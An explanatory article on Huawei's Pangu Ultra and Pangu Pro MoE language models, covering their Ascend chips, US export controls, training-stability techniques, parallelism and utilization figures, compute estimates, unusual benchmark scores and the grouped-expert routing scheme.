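# Huawei's Pangu Ultra and Pangu Pro MoE: large language models trained on Ascend chips

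## The two models, the chips and the reports

Pangu Ultra and Pangu Pro MoE are large language models from Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, phones and processors. Huawei described them in two technical reports in April and May 2025. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then answer questions, write code or work through mathematical problems. Most developers train such models on graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Huawei states that it trained both Pangu models on its own Ascend chips, which it calls neural processing units (NPUs). The United States restricts the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China, so a Chinese developer that can train a leading model on Ascend needs those chips less.

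### What Huawei released

*Pangu Ultra* (Yin, Huang, Song and colleagues, 2025) presented the larger model in April. The model has 135 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) using 8,192 NPUs, and offered it only to commercial customers. In May, *Pangu Pro MoE* (Tang, Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presented a model with 72 billion parameters, of which about 16 billion are used for any one token. Huawei trained that model on 13 trillion tokens using roughly 4,000 NPUs.

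On 30 June 2025 Huawei published the weights (parameter values) of Pangu Pro MoE. According to The Decoder's *Huawei is open sourcing AI models from its Pangu series*, Huawei posted them on the code-hosting site GitCode with basic code for running the model, and also announced a smaller 7-billion-parameter model. Anyone with suitable hardware can therefore rerun the benchmarks on Pangu Pro MoE and inspect its parameters, whereas outsiders have only Huawei's report on Pangu Ultra. Within a week of the release, a GitHub account had inspected Pangu Pro MoE's parameters and accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen.

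Both reports carry the byline "Pangu Team, Huawei", so the company that designed the chips and built the servers also trained the models and reported how well the whole system worked. Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's AI research laboratory, replied to the Qwen accusation, and *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (Zhang, 2025) treats the lab as the team behind Pangu Pro MoE. Seven people are among the core contributors to both reports. Pangu is also a commercial brand. Huawei launched the series in 2021, according to Zhang Xinyue (2025) of the news site TMTPost, and its cloud division sells Pangu models to industries such as finance and mining.

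In 2023, Huawei described PanGu-Σ, an earlier model with 1.085 trillion parameters that it trained for more than 100 days on 512 Ascend 910 chips. The parameter count was enormous for its time, but the model was trained on only 329 billion tokens, about a fortieth as many as Pangu Ultra. PanGu-Σ showed that Ascend chips could hold and update a very large network, but not whether they could sustain a training run as long as competitive models need. In July 2025, Noah's Ark Lab called Pangu Pro MoE the first model of its kind trained on Ascend, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei's AI Lab Fends Off Accusations It Copied Rival Models* (2025). PanGu-Σ also routed each token to a few specialised parts of the network, so the claim holds only if "of its kind" means something narrower than that. Huawei has since continued the line, releasing openPangu 2.0 in June 2026. Its largest version has 505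 billion parameters, according to Shenzhen Government Online.

### How to measure a training run

Training has two stages. During pre-training, the model processes trillions of tokens and adjusts its parameters to predict each next token a little better. This stage usually takes most of the computing. Post-training uses far less text. It typically starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to instructions. Reinforcement learning follows. The model generates its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

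Pangu Ultra is a dense model, meaning it uses every parameter to process each token. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture of experts (MoE). Its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are called activated parameters.

Engineers count computing work in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. A standard rule of thumb gives the total for a training run:

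training compute ≈ 6 × activated parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per activated parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, because the model multiplies by each activated parameter once and adds the result to a running sum. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. The rule leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text, but it is close enough for comparing models.

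By this rule, training a model with 1 billion activated parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. A chip running constantly at its peak speed of 256 trillion FLOPs per second (256 TFLOPS) would finish in about five and a half days. An MoE with 10 billion total parameters and 1 billion activated would take just as long by this rule, but the machine would have to store ten times as many parameters.

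Real chips do pause. They wait for data from memory, for results from other chips and for their turn in the schedule. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) measures how much of the peak survives:

MFU = FLOPs the model requires per second ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOPs per second of each chip)

At an MFU of 40%, the small run above takes about 13.6 days. MFU is relative to the chip's own peak speed, so a slow chip can have a high MFU. Calculating how much work a cluster does also requires the peak speed.

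### Why a Chinese developer would want another chip

The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it has changed the rules on what Nvidia may sell there several times. In April 2025, the month of the Pangu Ultra report, the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a processor that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits. It reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The Commerce Department used to presume that it would refuse applications to ship chips of the stronger H200 class to China. Since 15 January 2026, it has reviewed them case by case under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule also limits a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what it has shipped to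 customers in the United States.

Few of these chips seem to have arrived. A Commerce Department official told Congress on 14 July 2026 that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August Beijing was licensing imports case by case under its own system. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, and says that most of the chips the US allows each company to buy must stay outside mainland China. Nvidia's most advanced chips remain off limits. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department also tightened the rules on Chinese companies that rent such chips in data centres abroad, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

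Separately, the United States put Huawei itself on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, in 2019. In 2020 it extended the restrictions to foreign factories that use American technology to make chips Huawei designed. Huawei can therefore design AI processors freely but has trouble getting them made.

### The Ascend hardware

Tang and colleagues say they used Ascend 800T A2 servers, and Yin and colleagues cite Huawei's specifications for the same server. Each server holds eight NPUs with 64 gigabytes of memory apiece. Inside the server, Huawei's own links connect every NPU directly to every other. Between servers, the chips communicate over an Ethernet-based network at 200 gigabits per second. Pangu Ultra's 8,192 NPUs would fill 1,024 servers.

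Much of the engineering in both reports is due to the memory figure. At two bytes per parameter, Pangu Ultra's 135 billion parameters occupy 270 gigabytes, too much for four NPUs to hold. Training also needs room for the corrections to each parameter and for running averages of past corrections, which together take up several times as much memory as the parameters. The developers therefore have to split the model across many chips, which must exchange intermediate results throughout the run. Whenever the exchange is slower than the arithmetic, the chips sit idle and MFU falls.

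Tang and colleagues give a single NPU's speed as 256 TFLOPS in half precision (FP16, which stores each number in 16 bits) and its maximum power draw as 310 watts. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has a peak of roughly 990 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic. The Ascend figures may describe an older part than the one in the servers, because both match what Huawei announced for the original Ascend 910 in 2019, and the source that Tang and colleagues cite for the chip's architecture also dates from that year. Yin and colleagues give an MFU for Pangu Ultra but no peak speed, so readers need a peak figure from another source to convert that percentage into work done per second.

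### Who made the chips

Neither report names the exact processor, but A2 servers use the generation known in the industry as the Ascend 910B. The best physical evidence about how Ascend chips are made comes from its successor, the 910C. The Canadian firm TechInsights took apart several samples in 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), the firm concluded that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made the dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the processor's circuits. The high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the dies and supplies them with data, was an older type made by the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

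That finding also applies to the earlier chip, because Huawei builds each 910C from two 910B dies. TrendForce, a market research firm, summarises a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, whose sources say TSMC made more than 2 million 910B dies. The report also says Huawei has enough high-bandwidth memory for over a year of production. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* reports a higher estimate of nearly 3 million dies and says the Chinese company Sophgo obtained them as an intermediary before sanctions cut off the supply. The two Korean suppliers say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls.

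The TechInsights findings are stronger evidence than the totals, because TechInsights examined actual chips, while the totals rest on unnamed sources and analysts' estimates. Nobody has published a teardown of the NPUs that trained either Pangu model. Since the Chinese manufacturer SMIC also makes Ascend dies, the Pangu clusters could have contained silicon from SMIC or TSMC. "Trained on Ascend" therefore can't be taken to mean "trained on hardware made entirely in China". A country relying only on its own factories would face a harder problem than the one Huawei reports solving.

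Yin and colleagues trained Pangu Ultra with MindSpeed, a toolkit for Ascend, and Megatron, Nvidia's open-source framework for splitting large models across chips. Export controls don't stop Huawei from using public code, so this does little to weaken the claim about hardware, but it means Huawei's engineers started from methods that others had developed on GPUs.

### What the reports leave out

In both reports, the Pangu team gives the number and width of the layers, the phases of the training data, the learning rates and batch sizes, and the way it divided each model among the chips. A specialist can check these figures against one another, and inventing a consistent set would take some effort. For efficiency, Yin and colleagues give an absolute MFU, but Tang and colleagues give only a relative improvement over a baseline they do not quantify.

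Most of what the reports leave out is what a competitor would look for first. Neither team says how many days its run took. Readers can estimate this from the compute rule and an MFU, but the estimate assumes that the cluster never stops, and clusters of this size do stop. Typically thousands of chips work in lockstep, so one faulty chip or cable can halt all of them until engineers replace it and restart from a saved copy of the model. The reports don't give failure rates, the number of restarts or the share of time lost. Yin and colleagues show a smooth training curve for Pangu Ultra, without the sudden jumps in error that can damage a model. The curve is evidence of numerical stability, but it reveals little about how often the machines broke down.

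The reports also give no costs and describe no matching run on GPUs. Without one, nobody outside Huawei can tell how much longer the work took on Ascend, or how many more engineers it needed, than it would have on Nvidia hardware. The reports support the claim that Ascend chips can train these models, but can't show that they do so as cheaply or reliably as Nvidia's.

Both models learned partly from synthetic text, which other language models wrote. Yin and colleagues report using it widely in the phase devoted to reasoning, and Tang and colleagues used models to generate worked solutions to difficult problems. Neither team identifies the hardware that produced this text. If models running on Nvidia GPUs wrote some of it, those chips contributed indirectly to the result, even though all the training took place on Ascend.

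The reports also give no safety test results, although the weights of Pangu Pro MoE are available to download. Neither report measures how often the model refuses harmful requests, how easily a user can talk it out of refusing, or how much it would help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Both have a section on "alignment", which safety researchers use to mean making an AI system act as people intend, including when it could do harm. Here the term covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for following instructions and for reasoning. The scoring system for Pangu Pro MoE rewards correct mathematics and working code, uses a second model to judge open-ended writing, and penalises bad formatting and repetition. The benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction following.

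## Pangu Ultra: a 135-billion-parameter dense model trained on 8,192 chips

Pangu Ultra has 94 layers, which makes its training prone to sudden failures on any hardware, and its 8,192 chips can sit idle much of the time waiting for one another. Huawei's engineers changed the network's design to address the failures, and tuned the schedule and low-level code for Ascend to reduce the idle time. The design changes would work on any chip, so the efficiency figures are better evidence about Ascend itself.

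### Why deep networks are prone to loss spikes

During pre-training, engineers watch the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It should fall smoothly, but sometimes it jumps suddenly. Some of these loss spikes fade by themselves, but others do lasting damage. *ZClip* (2025), a paper on suppressing spikes, reports that the developers of a 540-billion-parameter model had more than 20. Each time, they went back to a saved copy of the model and skipped several hundred batches of data. Another team needed 30 extra days to deal with spikes in a 65-billion-parameter model.

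Pangu Ultra represents each token as a list of 12,288 numbers called the hidden state. Each layer changes this list in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. The training algorithm works backwards from the prediction error to compute a gradient, which is used to adjust each parameter. The gradient passes back through every step of every layer.

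Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023), in *Spike No More*, derived an upper limit on the size of that gradient. The limit is a product with one factor for each step. For a feed-forward step the factor is

1 + C × σ₁σ₂ / σ

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the step's two sets of weights, σ is the typical size of the hidden state entering it, and C depends on the network's width. Pangu Ultra has 188 such steps. If every factor were 1.05, an invented but convenient figure, the limit would grow about 9,600-fold from one end of the network to the other. In a ten-layer network it would grow 2.7-fold. A high limit doesn't force the gradient to jump, but it leaves room for a jump.

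Experiments fit this account. When Takase and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model in the usual way, its loss exploded after about 13,000 steps, while versions with small weights and a larger hidden state trained without spikes. In chemistry, *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports no spikes in models with fewer than ten layers and apparently more spikes as depth increased. Engineers also get little warning of a spike. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters, reports that the size of the gradient gives a clear signal only in the last ten training steps beforehand.

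### Depth-scaled sandwich normalization

Most large language models control the hidden state with pre-normalization:

h ← h + Step(Norm(h))

Here h is the hidden state, and Norm rescales the list so that its typical entry has size one, then multiplies each entry by a trainable number called a gain. This controls the size of each step's input but not its output, so if a step produces a very large output, the hidden state carries it into all the later layers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, tracked this effect in models of up to 3.2 billion parameters. With pre-normalization, the variance of the hidden state (the square of its typical size) came to grow exponentially with depth as training went on. When they also normalized each step's output, the variance grew roughly linearly with depth.

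Normalizing on both sides of a step is called sandwich normalization, and the open models Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 already used a version of it. Yin and colleagues add a rule for the starting value of the gain on the output side:

h ← h + Norm(γ, Step(Norm(h))), where γ starts at c/√L

L is the number of layers. Yin and colleagues set the constant c to 0.283 for attention and 0.432 for the feed-forward step, values they took from the typical size of each step's output at the start of training. With 94 layers, √L is about 9.70, so the gain starts at 0.283/9.70 ≈ 0.029 for attention and 0.432/9.70 ≈ 0.045 for the feed-forward step.

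If the steps' outputs are unrelated to one another, as they roughly are at the start, their variances add up. Each layer contributes 0.029² + 0.045² ≈ 0.0028, so 94 layers contribute about 0.27. Because of the square root, 940 layers would contribute the same total, with each layer adding a tenth as much. The hidden state starts with a typical size of 0.5, so it leaves the last layer at about 0.72. With gains of 1, the usual starting value, the 188 steps would bring it to nearly 14. Depth scaling also means that each step's output begins at less than a tenth of the size of the hidden state it joins, which is consistent with Takase and colleagues' advice to make steps small and the hidden state large.

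The calculation holds only at the start of training, which then adjusts the gains. In Pangu Ultra, the output gains ended up larger in the deeper layers, so those layers rely more on their own computations and less on the output of earlier layers.

### TinyInit

Training begins from random weights, and their typical size matters too. A common choice is √(2/(5d)), where d is the length of the hidden state. For Pangu Ultra that would be 0.0057. Developers often divide this by √L for the weights that produce each step's output, which here gives 0.00059. TinyInit, Huawei's alternative, uses one formula that takes in both width and depth:

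√(1/(2dL)) = √(1/(2 × 12,288 × 94)) ≈ 0.00066

The output weights therefore start at about their usual size, and the others start almost nine times smaller. The embeddings, which turn each token into its first hidden state, are an exception and start at 0.5. Yin and colleagues hypothesize that TinyInit helps by keeping weights on a similar scale across the model.

### What the comparisons support

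Yin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model twice on 300 billion tokens, once with pre-normalization and once with the new method, using otherwise the same settings. Only the pre-normalization run spiked. The new method also raised the score on LAMBADA, which asks a model to predict the last word of a passage, from 0.675 to 0.693. On WPLC, a similar test in Chinese, the score rose from 0.194 to 0.224.

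That comparison changes both the extra normalization and the depth scaling. To separate their effects, the team built a thin model with 1.6 billion parameters and the full 94 layers. Training this model with plain sandwich normalization still produced spikes. The depth-scaled version trained smoothly and reached a lower loss, so the scaling seems to matter at this depth.

The TinyInit comparison ran for 102 billion tokens. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, rose from 0.473 to 0.502, and the score on the Chinese exam C-Eval rose from 0.476 to 0.524. A composite of basic Chinese tests barely changed (0.538 to 0.537). Yin and colleagues call the model in this test "Pangu Ultra" but don't state its size, so it is unclear whether it had the full 135 billion parameters. Each comparison also appears to rest on a single pair of runs, so some of the smaller differences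 could be due to chance.

Yin and colleagues report no loss spikes in the full run of 13.2 trillion tokens. They give no threshold for a spike, whereas the *K2-Horizon* team uses a fixed statistical rule. Yin and colleagues also don't report a full-length run at 135 billion parameters without the two methods. This is understandable, since such a run would have cost about as much as training the model itself, but without it nobody knows how many spikes the methods prevented.

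Neither method depends on Ascend. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model trained with a simplified form of the depth-scaled normalization. Its developers, who credit Huawei's team among others for the technique, trained it on 2,048 B300 GPUs from Nvidia, whose hardware Huawei was trying to do without. Training covered 17 trillion tokens without a loss spike, but the developers also used several other stabilizing techniques, so the result doesn't show how much the normalization contributed.

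### Splitting the model across the cluster

The engineers divided the 8,192 chips in three ways at once: 128 × 8 × 8.

- Data parallelism: the cluster holds 128 copies of the model, each of which works on different text. The copies combine their gradients after every batch.
- Tensor parallelism: the eight chips in one server share each large matrix multiplication. They have to exchange results constantly, which is why this division stays inside the server, where the links are fastest.
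- Pipeline parallelism: eight servers hold successive blocks of layers, and each passes its results on to the next. This needs much less traffic, so the slower network between servers can handle it.

Each copy of the model is split across 64 chips, with about 2.1 billion parameters on each chip. The engineers also divided the running averages used in training among the copies to save memory.

A pipeline wastes time whenever it fills and empties. The last server has nothing to do until the first results reach it, and the first server runs out of work before the others have finished. Engineers call this idle time a pipeline bubble. They shrink it by cutting each copy's share of the batch into micro-batches that follow one another through the stages. With p stages and n micro-batches, the idle share is

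(p − 1) / (p − 1 + n)

For most of the run, each batch held 2,048 sequences, or 16 for each of the 128 copies of the model. With one sequence per micro-batch and eight pipeline stages, the bubble is 7/23, or about 30.4%. More copies would have made the bubble larger, because each copy would have had fewer micro-batches to fill its pipeline.

Huawei reduced the bubble with a technique that Nvidia researchers had published for GPUs. Each server holds six small blocks of layers from different depths of the network instead of one large block. A micro-batch passes through the eight servers six times, and each server runs it through only about two layers per pass, so the last server starts sooner. The formula becomes 7 / (7 + 6 × 16) = 7/103, or 6.8%, which matches the figure in Huawei's report. The technique also increases traffic between servers.

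Efficiency seems to have varied during the run. The batch held only 1,024 sequences for the first 1.2 trillion tokens, and the same formula gives a bubble of about 12.7% for that period if the engineers kept the same division of chips.

### From 43% to 52% utilization

With this division and some load balancing between stages, Pangu Ultra trained at about 43% MFU, the share of the chips' peak speed used for the model's own arithmetic. Further work, mostly on low-level code, raised MFU to 52%.

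One of the main changes was MC2, short for merged compute and communication. When eight chips share a multiplication, they normally have to gather the inputs before they start or combine the partial results after they finish, and their arithmetic units sit idle during these transfers. MC2 splits the computation and communication into small pieces and overlaps them, so a chip can send one piece while it computes another.

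Huawei also wrote a fused attention routine for Ascend. It does the whole attention calculation in one pass to avoid repeated access to the chip's main memory, much as FlashAttention does on GPUs. Training sequences often contain several unrelated documents, and the model must not use one document to predict another. A mask, which is a grid marking which tokens may interact, usually prevents this. For Pangu Ultra's longest sequences of 128K tokens, the grid would have roughly 17 billion entries. Instead of the full grid, the Ascend routine uses a reusable 2,048 by 2,048 template and the positions where documents end.

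The increase from 43% to 52% is nine percentage points, or about 21% in relative terms, though Yin and colleagues call it a 9% relative improvement. They don't break the gain down by technique or say which part of the run the 52% applies to.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a steady-state MFU of 21% on Nvidia's B300. That chip's peak is 2,250 TFLOPS, so each one did about 470 TFLOPS of useful work, compared with about 133 for an Ascend chip at 52% of its 256 TFLOPS peak. The two models and clusters differ too much for a fair comparison of the engineering teams. If accurate, Huawei's 52% does show that its software could keep thousands of Ascend chips fairly busy.

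### How much computing the run took

The rule of six operations per parameter per token puts the estimated total at

6 × 135 × 10⁹ × 13.2 × 10¹² ≈ 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOPs

Tang and colleagues state a peak of 256 TFLOPS per chip for the same type of server. If that figure applies here, 8,192 chips at 52% MFU perform about 1.09 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per second, and the run would take roughly 114 days without interruption.

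That peak may be too low. *Ascend to Science* (2026) lists it for the original 910A, which has 32 gigabytes of memory. It gives 294.9 TFLOPS for the 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, as Pangu Ultra's chips do. At that speed, the estimate falls to about 99 days. The official figures also need some care, because CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the official gain in peak speed between the two generations at 80 TFLOPS and finds that about a quarter of it seems to come from a change in how Huawei calculates the peak. A range of 99 to 114 days is reasonable for an uninterrupted run at 52% of peak speed.

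Yin and colleagues say Pangu Ultra used about 29% of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open dense model at the time. That implies about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs for Llama, which is consistent with its 405 billion parameters and roughly 15 trillion training tokens.

Pangu Ultra compares less well with DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-V3 activates 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the same rule it needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, less than a third of Pangu Ultra's total. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that training took 180,000 hours on Nvidia H800 GPUs for each trillion tokens. Pangu Ultra would have needed about 1.5 to 1.7 million chip-hours for the same amount of text. The larger part of that gap comes from Pangu Ultra's dense design. The rest comes from the hardware and how well it was used.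 Each H800 did about 340 TFLOPS of useful work, compared with 133 to 153 for each Ascend chip, partly because DeepSeek used faster 8-bit arithmetic for much of the training.

### Results after post-training

Huawei compared the finished model with DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025. As of April 2025, Pangu Ultra matched or slightly outperformed R1 on most of the tests Huawei chose.

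| Test | Pangu Ultra | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 80.8 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 74.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.5 | 65.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| Arena Hard (open-ended requests) | 91.5 | 92.3 |

These margins are thin. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one point is less than a third of a problem. Even the lead on GPQA Diamond is only about five questions out of 198. Huawei averaged several attempts per question, which reduces the noise, but doesn't say how many. If Huawei ran the tests fairly, the scores support a claim of rough parity with a leading open model of the time.

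### The odd scores of the base model

The results for the base model, which has been pre-trained but not post-trained, are stranger. Many are unremarkable, such as its 85.4 on MMLU, compared with 84.4 for Llama 3.1 405B and 87.1 for DeepSeek-V3. Others are very different from the rivals' scores, which match those in DeepSeek's own report. The last column below gives the range for four smaller base models that Tang and colleagues tested a month later.

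| Test | Pangu Ultra | Rivals in the same table | Smaller models in Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 99.0 | 84.8–89.2 | 81.9–93.1 |
| PIQA | 98.0 | 82.6–85.9 | 83.3–91.8 |
| RACE-High | 97.0 | 50.3–56.8 | 88.9–93.0 |
| C3 | 99.0 | 76.7–79.7 | 62.8–96.3 |
| DROP | 61.0 | 80.6–89.0 | 77.2–86.2 |

The widest gap is on RACE-High, a reading test taken from school exams, and a difference in test format probably accounts for most of it. DeepSeek scored this test by perplexity, which means the evaluator checks which answer text the model assigns the highest probability, instead of having the model pick a letter. That method gave the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 a score of 50.3, but Tang and colleagues report 93.0 for the 32-billion-parameter version. A smaller model of the same family is unlikely to read so much better, so the two teams almost certainly tested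 in different ways. If so, Pangu Ultra's 97.0 puts it a few points ahead of its peers, rather than the apparent 40 or more.

The HellaSwag score of 99.0 is harder to explain. Each question involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a short text, and people get about 95% right. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check all 10,042 public questions. It flagged 8.0% as having more than one correct option and 1.1% as having the wrong answer marked as best, so even a perfect reader should lose some points. The test format can also affect scores. In their tests, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored about 84% when judged by the probability it assigned to each option and 92% when shown all the options together, though OLMo 2, at the same size, gained nothing. Format could plausibly lift a model into the low nineties,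 but 99.0 is well beyond that.

Contamination is another possibility, since the model could have memorized answers if test questions or close copies were in its training data. Yin and colleagues say that the last phase of pre-training used in-house question banks and that about a fifth of that phase's data was instructions. They knew of the risk, because they built a modified version of one benchmark to limit the effect of leaked test questions. However, they used it only in the TinyInit comparison and report no contamination check for the main table. This does not prove that leakage occurred. Practice on exam-style questions could also have taught the model to handle multiple choice well without exposing it to the test.

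A third possible explanation is that Huawei used samples of about 100 questions for some tests, which would naturally produce whole percentages. Of Pangu Ultra's 28 base scores, 13 are whole numbers, including every one in the table above. Only nine of the rivals' 84 scores are whole numbers, about as many as chance would produce. A score of 97 on a sample of 100 questions has a margin of error of about three points, enough to make several of Pangu Ultra's leads uncertain. Small samples wouldn't explain its low score on DROP, a reading test in which the model writes its own answer and loses credit for surplus words, but a mismatch in answer format might.

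Huawei's claim that Pangu Ultra beat Llama 3.1 405B with 29% of the compute also relies on the table. Pangu Ultra also leads on MMLU-Pro (63.1 to 52.8), the mathematics test MATH (62.5 to 49.0) and the programming test HumanEval (81.1 to 54.9), so the claim doesn't depend entirely on the odd scores. Rerunning the tests with one format and the full question sets would have checked both the claim and the explanations for the odd results, but independent researchers couldn't do this without public weights.

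## Pangu Pro MoE: experts in equal groups, to keep every chip equally busy

A mixture of experts needs much less arithmetic per token than a dense model such as Pangu Ultra, but it adds another way for chips to end up idle. The experts take up too much memory for one chip, so engineers spread them over several. If a batch of text uses the experts on one chip more than the others, the other chips have to wait for that chip to finish. For Pangu Pro MoE, Huawei changed the routing rule so that every token uses the same number of experts from each of several equal groups, and normally put each group on its own chip.

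### How free routing overloads some chips

An ordinary router scores all the experts for each token and picks the K experts with the highest scores, wherever they are. In *Pangu Pro MoE*, Tang and colleagues measure the resulting unevenness with an Imbalance Score:

IS = (load of the busiest device − load of the least busy device) ÷ number of tokens in the batch

A device's load goes up by one each time a token uses one of its experts, so a token that uses three experts on the same device adds three to its load. A score of zero means all devices have the same load.

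The team simulated a router that picks eight of 64 experts at random for each of 16 tokens, with the experts spread over eight devices. Some imbalance was almost certain, because the chance of the 128 expert computations splitting into exactly 16 per device is below one in a million. On the same assumptions, the busiest device would get about 21 computations on average, a third more than an equal share, and the other devices would have to wait for it.

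Chance differences shrink in larger batches. With 4,096 tokens, the same calculation gives the busiest device only about 2% too much work. The simulation therefore describes a lightly used chatbot better than a training run. In training, the bigger danger is that the router keeps sending tokens to the same few experts. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but reports differ on how well this works. *Scaling Fine-Grained MoE Beyond 50B Parameters* (2025) reports that loads were generally balanced during training with 64 experts on eight devices. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), which covers a trillion-parameter model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that imbalance persisted despite such a penalty and was especially severe in post-training.

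### One expert from each group

Huawei calls its method Mixture of Grouped Experts (MoGE). Each layer of Pangu Pro MoE has 64 routed experts in eight groups of eight, plus four shared experts that process every token. A token passes through the layer in four steps:

1. The router multiplies the token's hidden state h by a weight matrix W to get 64 raw scores. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1: S = softmax(Wᵀh).
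2. Within each group, the router keeps the highest score and sets the other seven to zero.
3. The eight chosen experts process the token. The layer multiplies each output by that expert's score and adds up the results.
4. The layer adds the output of the shared experts.

If each device holds one group, each token requires exactly one routed computation on every device. The Imbalance Score is then zero for any batch, whatever its size or subject, whereas a penalty only encourages balance on average over the training text.

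The softmax covers all 64 experts, so a group whose experts all score low for a token has little influence on the result. Suppose the best expert in one group scores 0.30 and the best in another scores 0.01. The second expert contributes little to the result, but its chip does as much arithmetic as the first's.

The rule doesn't balance the experts within a group, and one of them could still take all the group's tokens. Huawei therefore kept a penalty as well:

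penalty = α × Σ fᵢpᵢ

Here fᵢ is the number of tokens that expert i receives divided by its even share, pᵢ is its average score, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If all experts are used equally, every fᵢ is 1 and the sum is 1. If 32 of the 64 experts received all the tokens and all the score, each of them would have an fᵢ of 2 and a pᵢ of 1/32, so the sum would be 2. Tang and colleagues report that this penalty worked better than a separate one inside each group.

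### Whether the restriction costs quality

There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose any eight of 64 experts, but about 16.8 million (8⁸) ways to choose one from each of eight groups of eight, which is 0.4% as many.

The effect on a single token is milder than this suggests. If the high scores fall at random, a token's eight best experts come from 5.4 groups on average. MoGE keeps the best expert in each of those groups and fills the other 2.6 places from groups that free routing would have skipped, so it replaces about a third of the token's preferred experts. The assumption of randomness seems reasonable. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov, 2026) found that each token in a small language model with free routing used 3.14 of the four groups on average, almost exactly the number expected by chance for that model.

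Molodtsov and colleagues also argue that grouping limits the combinations of experts a model can use, and that separate groups may learn the same skills because they all train on similar text. Training the same model with and without grouping would test this directly. Tang and colleagues report no such comparison, so their evidence on this point is indirect.

Huawei's researchers tracked which experts Pangu Pro MoE used on tests of Chinese and English knowledge, mathematics and programming. In the first layer, tokens went to the experts almost evenly. In deeper layers the experts specialised more, particularly on mathematics and programming. On general web text, each expert handled close to 12.5% of tokens, an even share, while the busiest expert in DeepSeek-V2, an earlier model, handled up to 30%. This suggests that Pangu's experts learned different things and that few were wasted. But the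 two models differ in much more than routing, and using experts evenly doesn't by itself improve a model's answers.

Molodtsov and colleagues did run matched tests. They trained language models of about a billion parameters on 49 billion tokens, three times with each method. Average perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 2.977 with MoGE and 2.985 with free routing, a difference well within the variation between runs. In an image classification test, both methods averaged 58.61% accuracy. The team was promoting a third method, so it had no obvious reason to favor MoGE. However, the groups in these tests were much less restrictive than Huawei's. The language model chose one of two experts in each of four groups, which allows 23% of the combinations possible with free routing, and the image model allowed about 10%. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how allowing only 0.4%,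 as Huawei's groups do, affects quality.

Other developers have used the stricter rule at scale. *Intern-S1-Pro* describes a model that also picks one expert from each of eight groups. Its developers built it by expanding a smaller model, and they tested two ways of filling the groups in a model of about 30 billion parameters. When every group started with copies of the original model's most heavily used experts, the new model slightly outperformed the original after 2,000 training steps. When the groups started with experts of different usage ranks, performance fell by more than 20 points. This is probably because every token must use one expert from each group, so a group without a good expert harms the results for every token.

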